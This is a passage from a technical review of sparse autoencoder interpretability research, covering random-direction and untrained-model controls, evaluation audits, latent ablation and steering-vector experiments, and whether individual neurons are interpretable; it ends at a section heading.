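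It is also debatable whether a soft-frozen decoder counts as random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that even with 73,728 random starting directions, the chance that one lies within 37 degrees of a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. A soft-frozen latent therefore has practically no chance of matching a feature exactly. It can get a good deal closer than a random direction, though. Turning a random vector $r$ by 37 degrees towards a feature direction $v$ that is perpendicular to it gives

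$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

so the latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Some of the fully trained SAEs in Chanin's tests on planted features averaged less than 0.6. A soft-frozen SAE can learn a lot, and it isn't that surprising that it scores well.

Korznikov and colleagues got better evidence by tightening the limit to 18 degrees, where a latent can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but probing was still 0.64 and causal editing 0.68. Because the probing and causal editing scores change so little when the directions become much more random, they are a poor measure of whether the directions are right.

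The fully frozen decoder is the real test of random directions. Its explained variance of 0.57 may look impressive, but a rough calculation shows that random vectors can get most of the way there without any learning. Suppose an SAE has 73,728 random writing vectors and picks the 160 that overlap most with an activation of length one. Each of them overlaps with it by about 0.066. If we add them up in proportion to their overlaps, the sum extends

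$$S = 160 \times 0.066^2 \approx 0.7$$

along the activation and about $\sqrt{S} \approx 0.84$ sideways, because the parts of the vectors that point elsewhere partly cancel. After the best rescaling, the sum explains

$$\frac{S^2}{S^2 + S} = \frac{S}{1+S} \approx 0.41$$

of the activation's squared length. When Korznikov and colleagues drew the writing vectors uniformly at random and trained the encoder, explained variance was 0.43. The 0.57 in the table is for random vectors drawn to have the same overall spread as real activations, so even those contain some information about the model.

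Random writing vectors can edit facts partly because, in RAVEL, researchers train a selection over all the latents, and many random vectors can add up to roughly the desired change. Steering by clamping uses only one writing vector, and a single random vector contains hardly any of the target concept. None of these tests involves clamping a single latent, so a tie in causal editing wouldn't mean that a random latent would work equally well for steering.

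The trained SAEs did better more often than the word "match" suggests. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and handicapped SAEs 30 times on each test, across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with three random seeds for each SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for causal editing. With only three seeds, the comparisons may have missed some real differences.

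Outside the middle layer of Gemma, trained and handicapped SAEs got similar editing scores (0.51–0.53 and 0.48–0.52), seemingly because editing barely worked with any of them. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, since it fails to change the intended fact but leaves all the others alone. One handicapped SAE on Llama scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and its latents did no better than guessing in the probing test.

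An SAE can reach a label accuracy of 0.88 or a decent probing score with writing vectors that are largely random, so neither result is good evidence that the vectors match the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their ICML abstract likewise concludes only that current metrics are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The November 2026 revision goes further and concludes that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms".

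One of the paper's arguments conflicts with that limit. Handicapped TopK SAEs also scored close to the trained version on real activations, and the paper infers that TopK's success with planted features was an artefact of the artificial data. But if these tests can't detect whether an SAE has found the right features, a close score doesn't show that the trained TopK SAE failed to find them. TopK might still find more real features than the other types.

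### Untrained language models

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of them. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. They also used the models' initial weights from before training.

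The negative control used the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so even repeats of the same word had different vectors. Labels were expected to be useless there.

Researchers labelled 100 random latents from each SAE and scored the labels with fuzzing. The scores for trained and randomised models were much closer to each other than to those of the negative control. Explained variance and other standard measures were also broadly similar. A latent can therefore get a good label even when the network has learned nothing and does no useful computation that the latent could be part of.

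This is less strange than it sounds. An untrained transformer still turns the same token into similar activations wherever it appears, so an SAE can give that token its own latent. The structure of the input also survives random weights. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is mostly zeros, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

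$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a sparse sum of new directions with exactly the same values $z$. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments, passing data through a random two-layer network left it at least as easy to describe sparsely as before, and sometimes easier. They leave open how much each effect contributes in a full transformer.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens, to look for differences that the scores had missed. In trained models, the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models it stayed low, so most latents probably responded to only one or a few tokens. The SAEs did capture what the model had learned, but the average label score did not reflect it.

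Several commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, make the same diagnosis. One argues that "is active on this token" is the easiest kind of label to predict from, and notes that all three sample latents the paper shows from the randomised model were of this kind. Others point out that the control wasn't new, since Bricken and colleagues had trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. They found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and could not make much sense of the rest. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone has.

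Heap and colleagues mostly agree with this in the later version of their paper. They write that their results don't imply that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones, only that a high average label score doesn't prove that they do. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most stable latents disappear when GPT-2's weights are random, which suggests that SAEs do learn more from trained models. The results from untrained models therefore give little reason to think that SAEs find nothing real, but they mean that high label scores, one of the most common reasons for thinking that SAEs find real features, aren't good evidence of it.

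### Checking the tests themselves

If label scores can't separate trained models from random ones, other tests might. Chanin's audit covers six of the tests in SAEBench, including the probing, labelling and editing tests that Korznikov and colleagues used. For the tests that work on artificial data, Chanin measured whether SAEs with better scores also had writing vectors closer to the planted directions.

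Probing did reasonably well on this check. With one latent and one planted feature, the rank correlation was 0.70, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. But with 16 latents, the test was too easy to tell the trained SAEs apart, because nearly all of them reached over 99% accuracy even though some had much more accurate directions than others.

The spurious correlation removal test did badly. It measures how well removing latents can rid a classifier of a misleading association, such as the assumption that all doctors are men. A perfect dictionary, built from the planted features themselves, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation, a test from the same family, had almost no correlation with the truth at its usual setting, and on real activations its scores often fell as the SAE trained. Chanin advises against using either test.

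The audit also helps show whether the gaps between trained and frozen SAEs could be noise. Chanin evaluated the same Gemma SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. For probing with one latent, this threshold was 0.035. The gap between the trained SAE and the fully frozen decoder was 0.03, which would be within the noise for single runs, though averaging over three seeds makes smaller gaps detectable. For the combined editing score, the threshold was only 0.004, so measurement noise can't explain the gap of 0.17. Retraining an SAE adds more variation than re-evaluating it (about 0.05 for the trained SAE's editing score), but the 0.17 gap is much larger than that too.

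Chanin couldn't check the labelling and editing tests against planted features, because the labelling test needs real text and the editing test needs a real language model. The editing test separates random directions from trained ones most clearly, but it is still unknown whether it also ranks trained SAEs correctly.

### A task with a known mechanism

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) describes a partial substitute for planted features in a real model. It uses a task that GPT-2 small can do and that researchers had already analyzed in detail. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object.

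In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small predicts the indirect object's name in a sentence that repeats another name. It uses a series of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Some heads detect which name occurs twice and where it appears. Later heads use this information to ignore the repeated name and copy the other one to the output. Three variables should therefore matter: the indirect object's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

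Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary for these variables from labelled prompts. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. An activation $a$ is then approximately

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the overall average and each $u$ is the vector for one variable's value in that prompt. To change the object from Mary to Mike, one subtracts the vector for Mary and adds the one for Mike.

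The researchers had reason to believe that the model uses these vectors, meaning that its later layers read them. When they split the later heads' attention scores into contributions from pairs of vectors, most contributions were close to zero, and the few large ones were the ones the known mechanism predicts.

An SAE might represent the same variables with different latents, so Makelov and colleagues didn't require its latents to match the handmade dictionary's. They edited each activation by removing one SAE latent and adding another, the same number of changes as with the handmade dictionary. An edit counted as accurate if the model then predicted the same next word as it did with the real activation from the altered prompt. They also measured how much of the original activation the edit removed, because an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could produce a perfect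 edit by swapping that latent. Such a swap would replace everything at once, so it would not show that the SAE had separated the variables.

SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty did much worse than the handmade dictionary, but Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs came close to it. When Makelov and colleagues froze an SAE's writing vectors at their random starting values, its edits were significantly worse. Random vectors scored fairly well in some of Korznikov and colleagues' tests, though. The limit of two latents probably explains much of the difference, because a useful edit can be built from dozens of random vectors but not from two.

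For this task, SAEs found directions that change the right variable about as well as directions built with knowledge of the mechanism. This is among the best evidence that SAEs can find something the model uses, but the conditions were favourable. The successful SAEs were trained only on prompts for this task, and the TopK ones used three active latents, the same as the number of variables. SAEs trained on ordinary web text, the kind people normally steer with, could not reconstruct the activations well enough for the model to do the task. The basic ReLU type also made worse edits when trained on web text.

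In the best results, the researchers picked the two latents for each edit by checking which swap brought the activation closest to the one from the altered prompt, so they already had the activation they were trying to produce. The edits were less successful when they instead picked latents by how well each one detects a particular name or order, which is closer to choosing by label. The method also requires knowing the right variables in advance, and no one has traced the mechanism in this detail for most of the things people want to steer, such as honesty or caution.

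## What happens when a single latent is removed

Anyone with a model and an SAE can remove a latent and see what changes, even without a known mechanism. Researchers set the latent to zero on ordinary text and compare the model's predictions with those it makes with the latent intact. Unlike steering, this doesn't require extreme values, because it removes only what the latent was contributing to the model's activation.

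### Latents as intermediate steps

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model correctly completed with "Sacramento". The sentence doesn't mention California, so the model presumably has to identify the state before naming its capital.

Measuring the effect of every active latent takes a separate run of the model for each latent at each token. Researchers often start with a quick estimate, called attribution:

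$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(x)\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the latent's value and $d_i$ is its writing vector. The gradient $g$ gives the change in the score difference between "Sacramento" and "Albany", the model's most likely wrong answer, per unit change in each entry of the activation. The estimate is exact only if the later layers respond linearly. In an invented example, a later neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 3, or 0 if it doesn't. Its input is 4, of which the latent supplies 2. The gradient is 1, so the attribution is 2, but removing the latent lowers the neuron's output by only 1, from 1 to 0. In the examples from Sonnet, the attributions and the true effects of removing latents had a correlation of 0.8.

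The five latents whose removal had the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. Several were only weakly active. The Lakers latent ranked 70th in activity on the prompt and the California latent 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects, so someone who looked only at the most active latents would have missed most of the steps.

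Templeton and colleagues then asked the model to name the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The latents for Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest effects on the answer, "Boston", but those for California and Los Angeles now had little effect. This is good evidence that the latents matter for particular steps, because latents that only made the model favour Californian topics should affect the answers to both questions.

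The researchers call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the latents with the largest effects mostly related to the input or the output, not to interesting steps in between. The researchers suspect that in those cases the relevant computation happens before or after the middle layer, the only one their SAEs cover.

### Removing gender from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the attention and MLP outputs, estimated each latent's effect on a task, and kept the latents with the largest effects and the strongest connections between them. They call the result a sparse feature circuit. To make the estimates more accurate, they averaged the gradient over ten points between each latent's original value and its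 replacement. In the neuron example, the gradient is 0 when the input is below 3 and 1 when it is above 3, so the average is about 0.5 and the estimate is close to the true effect of 1.

One task was to choose the right verb form after a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some latents in the circuit detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause about the managers, and a third group promotes singular or plural verbs. On average, circuits of fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the model's performance on such tasks, but some of those parts were reconstruction errors, which have no label. Performance fell sharply when Marks and colleagues left out the errors in the residual stream, so part of the computation depends on information that the SAEs had not captured.

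They also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the answer perfectly. The circuit behind the classifier's answers had 67 latents. The researchers read the texts that activate each latent, judged that 55 of the latents had nothing to do with profession, and set those to zero. The table shows the results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender would score 50% in the second column.

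| Classifier | Predicts profession | Predicts gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 87% | 24% |
| 55 latents removed | 88% | 54% | 76% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93% | 52% | 89% |
| 55 neurons removed | 76% | 73% | 42% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93% | 49% | 92% |

The researchers chose which latents to remove without using biographies of male nurses or female professors. Because almost none of the neurons were interpretable, they chose neurons using the balanced data, which included those biographies, but removing neurons still worked less well than removing latents. However, the "neurons" included single entries of the residual stream, and there was little reason to expect those to be meaningful. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar accuracy on this task with fewer latents and much less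 computing time.

The labels were useful, since people could use them to predict what the classifier would stop relying on. But the experiment removed 55 latents together, and a group of latents can cover all the information about gender even if each one is an arbitrary mixture, like the rotated latents that share a plane. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the group than about any single latent in it.

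### An effect through a dormant route

In the $(c, c)$ example, removing a latent changed the output because its direction overlapped with the one the model uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes another way an edit can have a misleading effect, by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ from its input to its output. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

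$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. The third carries the number from the input to the output.

Take the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two units and leaves out the one that does the work. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). We now replace the amount along this direction with the amount from a run where the input was 5, a procedure called patching. The two amounts are 0.71 and 3.54, so we add the difference, 2.83, times the direction, which gives

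$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction had carried the number. Removing everything along the direction is just as misleading. It leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, although the network computes its answer entirely through the third unit.

In both cases the first unit determines the size of the edit, and the second unit turns that edit into a change in the output. We can detect the problem by deleting the disconnected first unit from the direction and repeating the patch. The patch now changes nothing, because the second unit is 0 in both runs.

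Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of predicting the indirect object's name. They used optimisation to find directions that change the model's answer as though the two names had appeared in the opposite order, first in the neurons of one MLP layer and then in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that the MLP layer contributes almost nothing to this task. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

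| What the patch replaces | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The amount along the direction | 47% | 141% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 14% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on their own. The optimisation found an even stronger direction after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones.

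The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. In the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three attention heads known to copy the name don't read it. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects those heads' attention. This is close to direct evidence that the model uses the direction, but researchers could get it only because they already knew which heads to examine.

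The interpretation of the MLP result is open to dispute. The layer might hold two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out, and the patch might disturb only one. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because a great many MLP layers would have to work the same way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. It also points out that the edit is never longer than the natural difference between the two activations, so researchers can't detect the problem by checking the edit's size.

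A standard SAE should be less prone to this than a search for directions that change the output, because it has to reconstruct activations and a dormant unit contributes nothing to them. In the three-unit network, its latent would point along (0.71, 0, 0.71), which includes the disconnected unit but not the dormant one. An end-to-end SAE that has to match only the output would do worse. With writing vectors of length one, it could produce the output $x$ with the smallest latent activation by writing along (0, 0.89, 0.45), which is mostly the dormant unit. That may be one reason why Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs changed the later layers' activations so much until the team added those activations to the loss. Choosing latents for their effect on the output, for example by output score, might also favour directions that include a dormant unit.

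### The same latent in different contexts

For a latent to work as a steering control, removing it should have a similar effect wherever it is active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They removed one latent at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. Removing a given latent always changes the activation along the same writing vector, so any difference in the direction of the score changes comes from later layers.

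The researchers then used cosine similarity to compare how removing a latent changed the model's word scores in different contexts. If removing it lowers only the score of "apple" in one text and only that of "car" in another, the two changes are perpendicular, so their similarity is 0. A latent counted as having one consistent direction if the average similarity across pairs of contexts was high. If it wasn't, they tested for looser patterns, such as changes that all lie within a few dimensions.

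One group of latents came either from translation or from tasks that the model can solve only from the prompt, such as copying a random word that followed the same sequence earlier. These latents were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. The other group came from a test that changes which country the model assigns to a city.

| Latents | Tested | One consistent direction | A few dimensions |
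|---|---|---|---|
| In-context tasks, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |
| Countries, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Countries, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Countries, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

Fewer than 2% of latents in any group had one consistent direction, but the model may still use the rest. When Hoang and colleagues removed all nine TopK latents for one of the in-context tasks together, accuracy fell from 100% to 18%. Removing equally active random latents left it at 94%. A latent that helps with copying should affect "apple" in one text and "car" in another, so we would expect its effects to vary if the model uses it. This variation is a problem for steering, because a constant push can't adapt to the word the model has to copy.

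The results for country latents are more surprising, since one might expect removing a latent for France to have much the same effect in every context. However, the selection method picked 12,900 of the ReLU SAE's 65,536 latents, a fifth of the dictionary, and so many are unlikely to be closely tied to countries. About 5,200 of those were active in too few contexts to test. Of all the latents tested, 56% fitted none of the researchers' patterns, so the table reveals little about what those latents do. The experiment also covers only one layer of one model.

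### Latents for single words

Latents for a single word are the simplest to check because their labels are in little doubt. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed such latents at every layer of five language models and measured the score of the latent's own word. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE, the score fell significantly more than when they removed random latents of similar strength.

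The effects were often small and depended on the layer. The table compares two families of SAEs on the same two models. "Recovered" means the word's rank, read directly from the layer where the researchers removed the latent, was no more than twice its original rank.

| Model and SAEs | Significant layers | Change in score, first quarter of layers | Change in score, last quarter | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
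| Gemma-2-2B, Google's | 26 of 26 | −0.020 | −0.262 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.006 | −0.182 | 68% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Google's | 9 of 26 | −0.010 | −0.043 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.070 | −0.229 | 68% |

A change of −0.262 in a word's score lowers the odds of the word by about 23%, and a change of −0.020 lowers them by 2%. Removing early latents disturbed the later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as removing late ones did, although little of this disturbance reached the word's final score. Removing a latent changed the score by more than 0.1 for 58% of latents for numbers, compared with only 13% of those for ordinary nouns.

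Part of the late effect may come directly from how Gemma scores the next token. Cho and colleagues chose latents whose writing vectors align with the word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. Gemma also uses these embeddings to score the next token, so subtracting an aligned vector near the end of the model should lower the word's score regardless of the model's earlier computation. To check this, they compared some of the latents with others that were equally well aligned, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

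I think the choice of output matters more than that objection. The researchers looked at places where a word had just occurred and measured the model's score for the same word coming next. As with the latent for "primary", the model may mainly need such a latent to predict the word that follows, and this test doesn't measure that.

On Gemma-3-1B, the evidence that single-word latents are necessary is much weaker with Google's SAEs than with the BatchTopK ones. Whether a model seems to need the latent for a word therefore depends on which SAE is used. Cho and colleagues report that with Llama Scope, a third family of SAEs, the word recovered in 96–98% of cases after its latent was removed. They attribute this to how those SAEs were trained, but their full tests of Llama Scope used only Llama-based models, so the language model could also be responsible.

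### Latents that predict mistakes

A latent that is active when a model is about to make a mistake could be a useful warning even if it doesn't cause the mistake. If it does, removing it might also correct the answer. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish latents that cause mistakes from those that only predict them. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and Gemma 3 models with one billion and four billion parameters.

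Classifiers using up to 1,000 SAE latents distinguished wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.715, where guessing would score 0.5. But many latents responded to other things, such as the question's topic, the prompt's wording or which letter marked the correct answer. The researchers reworded the prompts, shuffled the answers and discarded latents that depended strongly on such details. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed all the filters, and the researchers chose 55 of these for experiments.

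Researchers set each chosen latent to zero or to its average value, or raised it by one of three amounts, and measured the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. Edits to the question or the answer options changed the gap by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active latents. They corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random latents. The chosen latents therefore had more influence than random ones, but few edits changed whether an answer was right. Across more than 41,000 edits, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong.

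At the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, the chosen latents changed the gap less than random ones did. An edit that favoured the correct answer under one wording or order of options could also favour a wrong one under another. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the latents reflect competition between answers in a particular context and are not the mechanism behind the errors.

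They also adapted HalluSAE, a published method for detecting hallucinations with SAE latents. Its latents changed the gap far more, by 1.76 on average, but did not correct significantly more answers. About 95% of these latents failed the filter for superficial details everywhere they were used. A large effect on the output therefore doesn't show that a latent is related to the mistake it predicts.

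These experiments edited one latent at a time in small models, but the cause of a mistake may be spread over many latents. The results are therefore better evidence about whether editing a single latent can correct an answer than about whether SAEs contain the relevant information.

### Failures of reading and of writing

Removing a latent can have an effect only where it is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) distinguishes two ways a latent can fail to control a concept. A latent that fails at reading stays inactive when the concept is present, so removing it changes nothing and it is useless as a monitor. If it fails at writing, pushing along its writing vector doesn't produce the concept, so it is useless for steering.

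Removing a latent can leave a feature unchanged even when steering with that latent produces the feature. In Bal's small artificial model, two features share a line and point in opposite directions. The SAE learns one latent for the line, which is active for the first feature and always 0 for the second. Removing the latent therefore has no effect on the second feature, but pushing it to a negative value reliably produces that feature. Someone who ran only an ablation test would wrongly conclude that the latent's direction has nothing to do with the second feature. People who use SAEs therefore need to test a latent in the way they intend to use it.

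### Decomposing a steering vector

Negative values also cause trouble when researchers use an SAE to interpret a steering vector made from examples. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that feeding such a vector to the encoder and looking at the active latents gives a misleading picture of the concepts it contains. They used a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 2B.

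Encoding a vector of zeros, a control that contains no concepts, gave nearly the same results as encoding the steering vector. The most active latent had a value of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros, and the second most active had 36 for both, so most of the apparent content came from the encoder's own constants.

Training sets these constants to suit ordinary activations, which have a large negative component along the top latent's direction whatever the text. A constant of about +86 offsets this component, so the latent usually stays near 0. A steering vector is the difference between average activations with and without the behaviour. Both averages contain the negative component, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The constant is still added, so the latent appears strongly active. Scaling the steering vector to the length of an ordinary activation doesn't help,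 because scaling can't restore the missing component.

Even with suitable constants, the encoder could not represent the concepts that a steering vector reduces. Suppose latents A and B have values of 2 and 1 on texts with the behaviour, and 1 and 4 on texts without it. If each latent's reading vector is the same as its writing vector, and A's vectors are perpendicular to B's, the steering vector contains +1 of A and −3 of B. The encoder returns 1 for A and 0 for B, which hides the larger change. If a third latent, C, is inactive on both sets of texts, perpendicular to A, and has a similarity of −0.82 with B, the encoder returns −3 × −0.82 = 2.46 for C, making it look like the largest component of the steering vector.

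Mayne and colleagues found both errors in the corrigibility vector. Of the latents active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour, so about half of the changes were probably negative. One of these latents had a similarity of −0.82 with a second latent, which the encoder included as part of the vector even though it was rarely active on either set.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of activations separately and subtracting the latents' values afterwards. Every input to the SAE is then an ordinary activation, and the differences can be negative. *Multilingual Steering by Design* builds its language vectors from differences of this kind. The method needs two reconstructions for each pair of texts, so the SAE can lose information twice. Mayne and colleagues had not yet tested whether a vector built this way steers like the original.

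## Neurons and weights as units the model already has

An SAE latent exists only because researchers trained a second network, so they need separate evidence that the language model computes with it. Neurons are already part of the model. A neuron's reading and writing vectors are weights that the model runs on, so researchers don't have to train anything more to get them, and everyone who studies the same model finds the same neurons. It remains uncertain whether single neurons do anything that people can understand or control.

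### How a gated neuron works

The simplest neuron computes one dot product and applies a ReLU. Most current language models use gated neurons, usually of a type called SwiGLU, which have two reading vectors: a gate vector $g$ and an "up" vector $u$. For an activation $x$, the neuron's value is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. It is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to 0 when $z$ is large and negative. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its writing vector. The table gives the value for four pairs of readings.

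| Gate reading | Up reading | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

When the gate reading is negative, the neuron adds almost nothing. When it is positive, the sign of the up reading determines whether the neuron adds $w$ or subtracts it. Researchers call these two cases the neuron's poles, and each can have its own meaning. In both cases the neuron adds some multiple of one fixed vector to the stream, as clamping a latent does.

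### The earlier case against neurons

Researchers moved to SAEs because neurons seemed hard to interpret. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

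Templeton and colleagues compared neurons with SAE latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. They inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random latents by hand and found that most of the neurons were active in several unrelated contexts. They then had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 of each and predict their activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents, whose activations were also more specific to the concepts in their descriptions.

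*Scaling Monosemanticity* also tested whether SAE latents were merely tracking individual neurons, which was possible because the residual stream contains the outputs of all earlier MLP layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

These low correlations don't necessarily count against either kind of unit. If a latent's value is the sum of $n$ independent, equally strong neuron outputs, its correlation with each neuron is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.3 for only eleven neurons. A latent for California could add up the outputs of a dozen neurons that each respond to some aspect of the state. But the correlations do mean that a list of latents describes the model quite differently from a list of neurons.

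### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field abandoned neurons because of a mistake. The standard explanation for neurons with several unrelated roles is superposition. Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret.

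Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, retrained this model with ordinary architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This suggests that a shortage of neurons didn't cause the mixing, since the smallest networks would then have mixed unrelated concepts the most.

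A second argument concerns a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the model was storing the car concept there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing in language models to neurons that start with one role and extend it during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its first and last roles were unrelated.

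In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns against reading these numbers too precisely, since they depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. Cammarata also counts each neuron's two poles separately, so a neuron with a different job at each pole looks cleaner than it would under a single label.

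The retrained image model is strong evidence that architecture can produce messy neurons, but weaker evidence about language models, where the audit is less thorough. Even perfectly clean neurons would not remove superposition from the residual stream, because it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. SAEs trained on the stream would still have to separate concepts.

### Sparsity, function and description

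Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in three ways.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A label that describes only a neuron's strong activations can therefore still cover most of what the neuron does.

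They then traced which earlier neurons had caused a given activation and which later neurons used the result, and grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important causally than the others, though some had several unrelated modes. Tracing these connections comes closer to testing how the model uses a neuron than a label score does, because it takes into account what later layers do with the neuron's output.

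Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them in words. Another model used the descriptions for three tasks:

- It predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy.
- It predicted strong activations token by token. Using these predicted values in place of a removed neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- It wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

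The 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which seldom resembles a neuron's description, so it is less impressive than it looks. Passages that nearly fit the description would make a harder test. The repair result is better evidence because it depends on whether the description is accurate enough for the model's own computation to continue. SAE latents can get good label scores without passing such a test, which is partly why latents from untrained models can get them too.

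### How many neurons each token needs

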